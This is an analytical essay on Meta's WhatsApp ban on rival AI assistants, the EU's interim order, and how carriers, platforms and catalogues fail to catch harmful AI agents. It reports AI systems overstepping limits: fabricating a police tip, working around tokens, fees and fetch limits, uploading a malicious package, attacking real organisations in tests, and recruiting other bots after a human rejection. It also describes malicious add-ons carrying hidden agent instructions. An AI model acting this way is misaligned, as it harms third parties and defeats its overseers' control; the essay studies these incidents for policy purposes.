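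Meta explained the change by saying it had designed the API for companies to talk to their customers, not to distribute standalone assistants, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*. In this explanation, Meta appeals to the product's purpose and doesn't suggest that the assistants were harming anyone.

The ban took effect on 15 January 2026. Before then, according to the EU's competition chief, people could use assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp. Afterwards, she says, only Meta AI remained (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

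### What the fee cost a rival

In early March, with the European Commission threatening to intervene, Meta offered to readmit rival assistants in Europe for 12 months in return for a fee. Dataconomy puts the fee at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per "non-template message", depending on the country. Non-template messages are free-form replies, which make up nearly everything an assistant sends.

Suppose the bride plans her wedding in one conversation with a rival assistant, which sends her 100 replies. The assistant's developer would owe Meta between €4.90 and €13.23, on top of the cost of running the model. Meta charges by the message, so the developer pays three times if the assistant splits an answer into three texts. A user who received 20 replies a day would cost the developer between €29 and €79 a month, which would be hard to recover from a free assistant.

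The clinic's agent could send the same 100 replies at no charge. According to Meta (2026), ordinary businesses paid nothing for free-form replies between November 2024 and the end of September 2026. Some difference in price might be fair, since ordinary businesses also pay Meta for the templates they use to start conversations, and an assistant that only answers questions sends few templates.

Judging by prices in Brazil, the fee was probably well above the cost of delivery. AI Productivity reports that AI providers there had to pay $0.0625 per message from 11 March 2026. An ordinary business now pays $0.0068 per reply beyond its free monthly allowance. If the March rate still applies, an AI provider pays about nine times as much to deliver the same text.

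### The Commission's order

The Commission opened its investigation on 4 December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Faces Risk of EU Restrictions Over WhatsApp AI Concern* (2026) reported on 15 April that the Commission had considered Meta's fee and still intended to intervene. On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days.

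An order of this kind, known as interim measures, protects competition while an investigation continues. The Commission has to establish two things:

1. The company has, at first sight, broken competition law.
2. Protection is urgent because competition could suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final decision.

Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures* cites this high threshold as one reason why the Commission rarely uses the power. It had done so only once before under the current regulation, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. (The Commission's press release on the WhatsApp order gives the year as 2009, which is a mistake.)

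According to that press release, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the European Commission found that WhatsApp has, at first sight, given Meta a dominant position in consumer communication apps since at least January 2023. The finding covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A company may legally hold a dominant position but not abuse it. The Commission considered the ban an apparent abuse because Meta had closed an interface that it had built for other companies and previously let them use. It regarded the March fee as equivalent to the ban in practice.

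The Commission argued that the matter was urgent because newcomers to the market for assistants can still challenge large companies. If smaller developers had to leave WhatsApp for several years, a ruling in their favour might come too late to help them. This argument is fairly convincing for a start-up that finds most of its users on WhatsApp, but less so for OpenAI.

The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. It doesn't settle whether Meta broke the law, a point the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026) made in February.

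It isn't clear when rivals stopped paying. Meta says its European charges ended on 13 May, almost four weeks before the order. But on 9 June Ribera still spoke of the fee in the present tense, so Meta may have waived some of the charges afterwards. Either way, Meta can't bring the fee back while the order is in force.

### Meta's arguments

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

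Meta is right that assistants can reach users in other ways, such as through their own apps and websites. The Commission thinks WhatsApp still matters, particularly for small companies. Crofts (2026) reported in March, in *Meta’s 'rather large' fee for AI bots is under EU review*, that Linsey McCallum, a senior antitrust official at the Commission, had called WhatsApp an important channel for smaller chatbots.

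How much the other routes matter depends on which legal test applies. Under the EU court's *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company generally has to share something it built for itself only if rivals can't do without it. ChatGPT, which had a large audience outside WhatsApp, would probably fail that test. But in February 2025 the court applied a less demanding test in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to admit an app from the energy company Enel for finding and booking charging stations (Clifford Chance, 2025). The court held that when a company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be an abuse even if rivals could survive without it.

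The Commission's description of the WhatsApp API closely follows that reasoning. Meta's argument about alternative routes will be weak if the courts agree that the API is a platform for others, and much stronger if they accept that Meta built it only for businesses to serve their customers.

The argument about technical pressure is harder to assess without traffic figures. General-purpose assistants can generate a lot of messages, since one user may ask dozens of questions in an evening. But limiting messages per second, whoever sent them, would control the load directly. Ribera said that Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes and that the order only required the company to resume what it had been doing until January. Meta's offer to carry the traffic for a fee also suggests that its systems could handle it, although the money might have paid for extra capacity.

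Meta's public complaint was about price. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, quotes the company as saying that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a "paid-for" product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay. In June this was only partly true, because nobody paid for free-form replies. The argument has been stronger since 1 October, because a clinic in Dublin now pays for replies beyond its free allowance, while OpenAI pays nothing to send replies to the same patients.

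The Commission could have required Meta to charge rival assistants no more than it charges other businesses. That would have avoided this odd result and still made it costly for Meta to price rivals out, because Meta would have had to raise the price for those other businesses too. But in June the ordinary price of a reply was zero, so the two approaches would have led to the same terms.

### The appeal

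Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) describes the case as a test of the Commission's rarely used power. The court appears not to have ruled yet. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend an interim order, and Meta's October price list still showed free access across the EEA.

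One precedent favours Meta. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, a company that sells data on pharmaceutical sales, to let competitors use the system of sales regions it used for its German reports. An EU court suspended the order the same year, as Houthoff's *A rare show of force* notes. But IMS Health had never opened its system to those competitors, whereas rival assistants were already on WhatsApp when Meta changed its terms.

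### Italy, Brazil and everywhere else

Italy acted first. Its competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp when the new terms appeared. The authority added the terms to that investigation and issued a temporary order about a month later, on 24 December 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*. The Commission took six months to act after opening its own case. The law firm attributes the difference to lower thresholds and simpler procedures at national level. The Commission has to follow nearly the same steps for a temporary order as for a final one, including giving the company access to its file and holding a hearing.

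But Italy's quick order didn't secure free access. From 16 February Meta charged AI providers $0.0691 for each reply to an Italian user, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*. If an authority orders a company to admit its rivals but doesn't set a price, the company may replace the ban with a fee. The Commission saw this happen in Italy, and then in its own case, before it specified that access must be free.

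Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend the ban on 12 January 2026, three days before it was due to take effect. A federal court soon suspended CADE's order at Meta's request. CADE later rejected Meta's appeal to keep the ban, according to AI Productivity, and Meta began admitting assistants for a fee.

| Users in | Authority's order | Rival assistants on WhatsApp | Charge per reply |
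| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 24 December 2025 | Allowed | $0.0691 from 16 February 2026; free since 13 May |
| Rest of the EEA | 9 June 2026 | Allowed since 11 March 2026 | €0.0490 to €0.1323 at first; free since 13 May |
| Brazil | 12 January 2026, which a court suspended | Allowed since 11 March 2026 | $0.0625 when the fee began |
| Türkiye | Meta cites a legal requirement | Allowed since 15 October 2026 | Free |
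| Other countries | None that Meta recognises | Banned | None |

Meta allows rival assistants in only 32 countries. Its October 2025 ban still applies in the United States and India. Developers have to check the country code of each user's phone number, because it determines whether their assistant may reply and what they pay.

### Meta's agent for businesses

Meta also competes with the companies that supply agents to ordinary businesses. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) reports that Meta had introduced its own business agent only days before the Commission's order. The clinic could now answer patients with Meta's agent instead of an outside vendor's.

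Meta charges $2 per million tokens (the small units of text a language model processes) for its agent, or about four to five cents per message, including delivery. A clinic with an outside agent pays the agent's supplier and, since October, also pays Meta for delivery. Meta estimates that 1,000 replies in Brazil cost $40 to $50 with its agent, about $97 with an advanced outside model and about $27 with a simpler one.

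Outlook Business' *WhatsApp is launching a new pricing structure later this year* says that the changes raise costs for companies that rely on outside models such as ChatGPT and Claude. But the delivery charge explains little of Meta's price advantage over advanced models, most of which comes from its estimate of what those models cost. The 0.68-cent charge adds about 8% to a nine-cent reply from an advanced model, but 34% to a two-cent reply from a simple one. To judge whether the pricing is fair, a regulator would need to know whether Meta's price of four to five cents covers its own costs.

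The Commission's order doesn't address this, because it protects only general-purpose assistants. If the clinic switches to Meta's agent, Meta becomes both the agent's supplier and its gatekeeper. Meta could then fix a fault in the model, which it can't do with an outside vendor's agent, but it would also have a commercial reason not to suspend the agent.

### Assistants on Android

In July 2026 the Commission adopted measures on AI assistants' access to Android. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* compares them with the WhatsApp case. The Android measures rest on a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties in advance on the largest platforms. Under the DMA, the Commission only has to show what the duty requires and doesn't have to prove dominance or abuse.

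Article 6(7) requires Google to let other companies' products work with the same Android features as its own products, effectively and free of charge. In January, the Commission opened proceedings on the features available to Google's AI services, such as its assistant Gemini. For the bride, this access could determine whether a rival assistant can act across the apps on her phone, as Gemini does, or only answer questions inside its own app.

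Hausfeld points out that the Commission relied on ordinary competition law against Meta even though WhatsApp is also subject to the DMA. This is probably because the DMA's Article 6(7) covers operating systems and virtual assistants, while its main rule for messaging services covers exchanging messages with other such services. Neither clearly gives a chatbot the right to use a business API.

Access to a phone's functions also carries more risk than access to WhatsApp's business API. A rival assistant on WhatsApp can mislead the people who write to it, but one with deep access to Android might read a bank's security codes or delete photos. Article 6(7) therefore lets Google take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity, if it can justify them.

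### Telling a safety rule from an exclusion

The WhatsApp ban would have been a poor safety rule. It depended on what a company was selling, so it allowed a careless clinic's agent but excluded a careful developer's assistant, even if both used the same model. It also didn't apply to Meta AI. In March, Meta was willing to lift the ban for a fee of 13 cents a message, which would make no sense if the assistants were dangerous.

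Meta could have made a reasonable case for stricter rules on general-purpose assistants. The clinic's agent mostly discusses appointments, but people ask a general assistant about anything, including medicines and suicide. WhatsApp's strongest checks apply when a business writes first, so they don't cover most messages from an assistant, which mostly replies. Meta could have required developers to test for dangerous advice, provide a way to report it and keep records of serious incidents. If it had applied the same requirements to Meta AI, the claim that it was excluding competitors would have been much weaker.

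Identical rules aren't always necessary. Meta can inspect its own model and withdraw a bad update within minutes, but it can't do either with a rival's. It might therefore reasonably ask outside developers for evidence that it already has about Meta AI. But a gatekeeper can make such demands expensive or slow to meet. A developer may also hesitate to give a competitor details of its product. Van Loo identified this as one of the drawbacks of using large companies to police others. An independent tester could examine both companies' assistants and give Meta only the results.

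Google Play's rule against autonomous use of Android's accessibility interface is harder to judge. It protects people from agents that could take over their phones, but it could also hold back competitors, because Google can build its own assistant into Android and give it other ways to operate apps. Apple's treatment of AI coding apps raised a similar conflict between security and commercial interest. In both cases, the safety reason could be genuine even if the rule also benefits the gatekeeper.

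The Android Auto judgment offers a way to handle such cases. Under it, a platform may refuse access that is technically impossible or would endanger its security or integrity. Otherwise it must find a way to admit the app within a reasonable time, and may ask for a fair payment. The platform has to provide the evidence for its refusal, which seems right because outsiders can't see its systems. So to keep a rival assistant out on security grounds, Google would have to identify a specific risk, not just say that agents are risky, and explain why a narrower measure, such as asking the user to confirm each payment, wouldn't be enough.

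### Removing a harmful assistant

The Commission's order probably doesn't stop Meta from removing a rival assistant that harms people. The order restores the terms from before October 2025, and WhatsApp's ordinary business rules let Meta suspend accounts for scams and other violations. If someone hijacked Poke and used it to send phishing links, Meta could presumably block it as it would block the clinic.

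The order makes some actions riskier for Meta. Meta's terms normally allow it to end a contract without giving a reason, but doing so to a rival assistant would look like the refusal of access that the Commission has prohibited. A new safety rule that applied only to general-purpose assistants might also conflict with Meta's duty to restore the old terms. The Commission's press release doesn't mention an exception for new safety rules, so Meta would be wise to consult the Commission before introducing such a rule.

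The penalties could also make Meta hesitate to remove a rival assistant. Meta faces a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaching the order, and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover if it doesn't comply. The order sets no comparable penalty for leaving a doubtful assistant online for another week. This probably matters little for phishing, where the evidence is clear, but it matters more when an assistant gives bad medical advice, because Meta might have to explain why it removed a rival for mistakes that Meta AI also makes.

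Meta could reduce this risk by basing any suspension on specific messages, telling the developer which rule the messages broke, and sending the same evidence to the Commission. It could restore service once the developer had fixed the fault. A regulator could help with an access order that lets the gatekeeper suspend a rival immediately for serious harm, if it reports its reasons within a day or two and applies the same standard to its own assistant.

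Meta labels messages from AI providers "general_purpose_ai" for billing, so it can already tell which accounts belong to them. Meta could use the label to investigate a faulty assistant quickly, or to put rivals at a disadvantage.

None of these cases deals with misconduct by Meta AI. If the assistant gave the bride's guests dangerous advice, Meta would have to act against its own product, and no other company could remove it from WhatsApp.

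## What the gatekeepers do not reach or detect

Carriers, platforms and app stores can miss a harmful agent if it reaches people by a route that doesn't require registration, or if it belongs to a properly registered business and sends messages that look ordinary.

### Agents on a personal account

OpenClaw, an assistant that became popular in early 2026, runs on people's own computers. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), it connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, iMessage and Signal, and a typical installation can also run commands, open files and send data over the internet. Because the code is open source, anyone can copy and change it, and no company can switch off every copy.

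Suppose the bride connects OpenClaw to her own WhatsApp account. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the agent joins through the linked devices feature, which people normally use to read WhatsApp on a laptop. The connection relies on Baileys, an unofficial client, meaning software that operates an account without the platform's own automation interface. Findstack's *Connect OpenClaw to WhatsApp* quotes Baileys' own notice that WhatsApp has not authorised the project.

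WhatsApp is still the gatekeeper on this route, but its rules for business accounts don't apply. The bridge has no templates, sending tier or quality rating. WhatsApp's main sanction is to close the account, and Chat SDK's *Baileys (WhatsApp)* warns developers that it may do so. EasyClawd, a company that hosts OpenClaw for customers, doesn't offer WhatsApp because unofficial clients can get accounts banned, according to its *Not Supported* (2026).

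The threat of a ban is weaker for an individual. OpenClaw's documentation recommends giving the agent its own number, mainly to keep its conversations separate, so a ban on the agent's account need not affect the owner's personal one. WhatsApp can recognise machine-like sending even though messages are encrypted, but an agent that answers a few dozen messages a day produces little evidence of automation.

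Businesses can use the same route. Conversion System's *WhatsApp AI Agent with OpenClaw*, a vendor's guide, gives the example of a front-desk agent that tells a dental practice's patients whether it takes their insurance. Patients see a normal chat, with typing indicators and read receipts. A clinic that did this would avoid Meta's template review and quality ratings without its patients knowing.

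WhatsApp's strictness has contributed to the use of unofficial clients. OpenClaw used to support the official business route, according to *WhatsApp (web channel)*, a page of its documentation. The developers dropped that support because WhatsApp kept blocking accounts that sent dozens of assistant messages. Since January 2026, WhatsApp's terms have also excluded general-purpose assistants in most countries. In those countries, someone who wants a personal agent on WhatsApp has few options except an unofficial client.

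One remedy is to give agents a separate, official way to connect, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls an "agent channel". Separating agents' traffic from people's could let a platform shut out a spreading malicious program without cutting off human users. To attract agents, the platform could set higher limits on their channel than on the one for people.

Telegram's bot interface already works somewhat like this, and EasyClawd steers its customers towards it, which is modest evidence that owners will choose a visible route if it works better. But the channel has no effect on agents that stay outside it. Chan and colleagues thought platforms might need to act soon, because agents at the time struggled with interfaces designed for people. Agents have since become much better at using those interfaces, so convenience is now a weaker reason to use the channel.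 The platform would also decide which agents to admit, a power that Meta has already used against its rivals.

### Catalogues of add-ons

OpenClaw gains new abilities through add-ons called "skills". Each combines a program with plain-language instructions to the agent on how to use it. People share skills through a catalogue called ClawHub, which held more than 56,000 in July 2026. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), published two months earlier, reported just over 5,700.

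ClawHub's operator is a fairly lenient gatekeeper. Anyone can upload an add-on, according to *VeriGrey* (2026), and the second most downloaded one lets agents find and install others on their own. When it is unclear which add-on a request refers to, OpenClaw searches the catalogue and takes the top result. An agent may therefore be running software its owner never chose. Apple's rule against downloading code that adds features would prohibit such installations in an iPhone app.

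*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* cites records of 335 malicious add-ons on ClawHub. That would be about 6% of the smaller catalogue, if the two figures describe the same period. A malicious add-on can contain hidden instructions for the agent or copy the owner's files and send them elsewhere.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) says that ClawHub does a baseline review of submissions. The paper also recommends Skill Vetter, an add-on that scans others for warning signs such as vague descriptions and requests for unnecessary access. But malicious add-ons often have professional documentation and harmless names, so a scanner shouldn't give much weight to a respectable appearance. *VeriGrey* points out that scanners also judge each add-on separately. An add-on that reads contacts and another that sends messages may each be harmless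 until an agent has both.

Stricter default settings would probably help more. ZeroClaw, a rewrite of OpenClaw, makes users install the ClawHub connection themselves and lets the agent use only approved commands to contact the network. The objection is that people install these assistants because the software can do almost anything, and someone who finds ZeroClaw too restrictive can go back to OpenClaw.

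Removing a malicious add-on quickly may not prevent harm. During a security test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to Python's public software catalogue. Android Authority's *Claude hacked three real companies* reports that the package stayed up for about an hour, ran on 15 systems and exposed a security company's credentials. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to be in a simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left it connected to the internet.

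Mythos 5 also tried to get money for a phone number, which many websites require to open an account. This requirement can slow an agent down, but not if its deployer has given it a payment card.

### Email, websites and software from outside the stores

Other routes have gatekeepers too, but most of them know less about the deployer than a carrier does.

| Route | Who could stop the agent | What they can act on |
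| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts from the owner's own phone | The carrier | Volume and spam reports |
| Unofficial client on WhatsApp | Meta | Sending patterns and user reports |
| Email | The recipient's mail provider | The sender's domain, complaints and content |
| A form on someone else's website | The website's owner or its security company | The form's content and the visitor's behaviour |
| The deployer's own website | The hosting company or domain registrar | Complaints about a particular address |
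| An app from outside a store | The maker of the operating system | The developer's identity and known malware |
| An add-on | The catalogue's operator | The add-on's code and description |

If a carrier suspended the clinic's campaign, the agent could email the same patients that afternoon. US law lets businesses send marketing emails without prior consent if they honour opt-outs. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to its users to authenticate their domain, offer easy unsubscription and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. At 900 messages a day, the clinic would not face the stricter requirements for bulk senders. Gmail can scan an email's text, so it might catch a fraudulent offer that a volume limit would miss, but it cannot check whether a patient needs to fast.

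Gatekeepers often wait for someone to complain about a specific address before acting against a website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) links to its summary of a study of 88 sites that hosted AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent. Five companies, led by the website security firm Cloudflare, provided most of the sites' infrastructure. Google, another provider, said it couldn't investigate without knowing which domains were involved.

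Software from outside an app store may face no review. People install OpenClaw on their computers this way. Google's developer verification will identify the developers of apps that Android users install from elsewhere, and desktop systems can block known malware. An assistant that sends a foolish message isn't malware, so neither check would stop it.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

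On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the police launched to gather tips, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

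The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. It then asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. Bot Mutiny's account quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions didn't prohibit sending forms.

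No carrier, messaging platform or app store could realistically have noticed this, because the model sent no text messages, used no messaging account and didn't run inside an app from a store. An internet provider carrying the traffic would normally have seen only an encrypted connection to a public website.

The recipient's spam filter stopped a false tip submitted by Anthropic's Claude. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The filter might not have caught a more careful tip with a name and phone number.

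Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and objected to "an AI system presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person". In Anthropic's view, the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The model's intent matters for judging the model, but a detective who received the tip would have wasted just as much time regardless.

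The police case was one of several. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

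Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Most involved what it calls "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Only the agent and the website were involved in that exchange, so the agency had to rely on its own security.

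Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It also built tools that blocked all the reported cases in tests. This is encouraging, but tools built after an incident should be able to block it, so the tests are little evidence that the tools would block the next one. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that works on AI oversight, said the disclosures showed the need for independent verification.

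### Misconduct that looks normal

If Claude had texted its false tip from a properly registered number, a carrier would probably have delivered it. The tip was a single polite message without a link, and nothing in it would have shown that the sender hadn't seen anyone.

A registered business can cause similar trouble when its agent makes a false promise. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Moffatt kept a screenshot and took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. In 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812 and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the chatbot had sent the same promise by text, the phone carrier would have seen a verified company answering its own customer.

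Harm to a few people barely changes a large sender's complaint rate. Suppose a company's agent sends 200,000 texts a day and misleads 20 recipients, or one in 10,000. Most of them would believe the text and not report it. Even if all 20 reported it as spam, the complaint rate would be 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% that may get a sender suspended.

An agent that goes beyond its instructions can also treat a gatekeeper's refusal as an obstacle. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in its security tests had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate doesn't apply to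 a clinic's booking agent.

Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* describes an agent that submitted material on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After a human reviewer rejected the material, the agent posted a public summary of its progress and invited other automated systems to continue. Another agent found the message and continued the work.

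In the clinic's case, the equivalent might be an agent that can't get a text through to a patient, so it emails her, phones her and finally messages her husband. Each gatekeeper would see one or two ordinary messages, and only the agent's harness would have the whole sequence. The clinic can reduce the risk by having the harness stop the agent and ask a person when a message is blocked.

### Why the business's name isn't enough

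The carriers created 10DLC registration to find out who was responsible for unwanted texts. A company's name and tax number suit that purpose because they rarely change. The clinic's vendor, however, could replace its model in an afternoon, or use a cheap model for simple questions and a better one for difficult ones.

Naming the model would also only partly explain an agent's behavior, because two clinics can use the same model with different instructions, tools and patient records. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that even separate sessions of one system can behave differently because of what users tell it, a malfunction or an attacker. Official descriptions of a model can be out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

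To judge what an agent did, an investigator needs a record of its actions. The deployer, its vendor or the model's developer may have one, but the carrier doesn't. Even a complete record can be hard to use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how it looked for cases in which its models had broken into real systems:

1. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents.
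2. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it found a set that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.
3. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million.
4. It had Claude review those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

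A developer can do this with its own tests, but reading customers' conversations on the same scale would be a serious intrusion, especially if they included patients' medical questions. If the bride ran both OpenClaw and its model on her own computer, the only full record would be there.

### Identifiers for agents

Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each running agent an ID. The ID would contain a unique code and information such as a description of the system, its past incidents and links to any agents it created or that created it. In their suggested format, the first part of the code identifies the system and the second part identifies the session.

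A system code would close a gap in 10DLC. If 200 clinics used the same vendor's agent, their texts could all carry the same code. A carrier that received complaints about three of the clinics could see that they used the same agent and warn the other 197, instead of treating them as unrelated brands.

The proposal includes a scenario in which someone uses an agent to run scam calls:

1. The agent creates several others to make the calls, and each gives its ID to the phone service.
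2. The phone service stores the ID with its record of the call.
3. Victims complain, and the phone service informs the police.
4. The police ask the companies that run the agents for their logs, with a warrant if necessary.
5. The links between IDs lead to the original agent and its user.

The paper claims only a modest benefit. Police could often trace the same callers through their internet addresses, so IDs might only save time. The scammer could also use a service that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agents himself. The suggested answer is for phone services to refuse agents without an ID, but then a hobbyist who runs a legitimate agent at home could lose access too. Chan and colleagues suggest giving such people a simple, automated way to get IDs, similar to how Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites.

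An agent's ID is only useful if others can trust it. Someone might alter it in transit, invent one or attach an honest agent's ID to a different agent. Digital signatures can help with this, but they can't stop a person from lending an ID to someone else or show that the information in the ID is accurate.

Certificates of good behaviour have a poor precedent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites had more reason to want the badge. A "safe agent" badge could attract dubious operators for the same reason.

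Privacy is a harder problem. If the bride's assistant showed the same ID to her florist, her bank and her doctor, the three could combine their records and learn a lot about her. Advertisers could target the agent, and a government could demand to know who owned it. A service might refuse people whose agents resembled those of past offenders. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This would keep her name from the florist, but a leak at the intermediary could still expose it.

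Whoever ran the ID system would gain power over everyone else's agents. A large company could refuse to recognise IDs from competitors' systems, and businesses might find it hard to leave a system once their customers relied on its IDs. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper therefore recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. Services could slow down agents without IDs, but should still admit them. This seems a sensible compromise for texts, because an agent without an ID could answer a few patients but couldn't send texts in bulk.

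Websites have started to use a simpler version. Since 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has attached a digital signature to its web requests, which Cloudflare can verify for the sites it protects. The signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not which user sent it or what the agent had done before. If Anthropic's test agent had signed its requests this way, the Philadelphia police could have rejected its tip automatically or contacted Anthropic in July. US carriers' registration includes no equivalent signature.

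### Telling people that the sender is an AI

An easier remedy is to require agents to identify themselves as AI. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required this of AI systems that interact with people, unless it is obvious that they are AI. Since 2019, California has banned using bots to mislead people online about the bots' artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

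To do this, the clinic would only need to add one sentence at the start of a conversation. A patient who knows that software wrote the advice about fasting may phone to check it. She may also trust it anyway, or start doubting correct reminders.

Disclosure is much less useful against fraud, since a scammer's agent can claim to be human. A carrier or platform could add the label itself, but it would first have to know that an AI wrote the message, which it can't easily tell on a personal account. Mixed authorship also complicates labeling. If the bride's agent drafts a message and she changes two words before sending it, a label might mislead her guests more than it helps them.

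The label also doesn't identify which AI is involved. If a patient reports that "an AI" gave her bad advice, the carrier doesn't have enough information to find 199 other clinics whose AI has the same fault. Chan and colleagues therefore regard IDs as an addition to disclosure rather than a substitute.

### Sharing incident reports

In the Philadelphia case, the police had the false tip and Anthropic had the transcript that explained it, but neither connected the two for over two months. Routine sharing of incident reports could shorten that delay.

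According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a reporting system would need a way for people and agents to file reports, a filter for spurious ones, and someone to analyse the rest and respond. For agents that people run themselves, recipients' reports may be the only outside evidence. The paper found that existing systems, such as public databases of AI incidents, didn't commit any company or government to act.

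If this approach were applied to texting, a carrier that received several complaints about the clinic could notify the messaging provider, which could notify the clinic, its vendor and the model's developer. The developer could then look for the same fault elsewhere. A developer that discovered a hijacked agent could also warn carriers before recipients complained.

A useful report might compromise the patient's privacy by including her name and medical details. The carrier could instead send only the agent's ID and the time of the message, and whoever holds the transcript could look it up, but this would work only if someone had kept a transcript.

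Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. A report can damage a developer's reputation, and a clinic might fear that admitting a fault would get its campaign suspended. Bot Mutiny summarises a Verge report that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May 2026. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached the company. Confidential reporting, which aviation uses, might encourage more openness, but it would also keep the public from learning which agents are unsafe.

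Small deployers would need a very simple reporting system. A clinic can't employ someone to write technical reports, so its messaging provider would probably have to supply a form and handle most of the reporting. The system would also attract abuse. An agent could write hundreds of convincing complaints about a competitor, and reviewers might overlook a real emergency among them. Requiring reporters to identify themselves would reduce this abuse but make reporting riskier for whistleblowers.

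By late 2026, existing arrangements covered only parts of this. Anthropic voluntarily notified each government agency affected by the cases in its October report. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition focuses on severe harm and loss of control, so a false tip in a spam folder would be unlikely to qualify. Companies including Google also exchange scam warnings through the Global Signal Exchange, which began in 2024. A pattern of subtly wrong answers is much harder to describe in such a warning than a malicious web address, and carriers have no established channel for reporting one to an AI developer.

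### Making gatekeepers pay for fraud

Gatekeepers might look harder for fraud if they had to pay for what they missed. Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, banks and phone carriers must compensate victims of some phishing scams if they neglected specific duties. A carrier must accept texts that display a business's name only from authorised aggregators, and it must filter out known phishing links. The bank pays if it failed in its duties, and the carrier pays if only the carrier failed. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss.

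This helps victims in cases involving AI, because they don't have to prove that an agent wrote the text or explain how the agent worked. But the framework excludes scams in which the victim authorised the payment, so it wouldn't help someone whom an agent had befriended for weeks and persuaded to send money. It also doesn't cover messaging platforms such as WhatsApp, and scammers can move to those.

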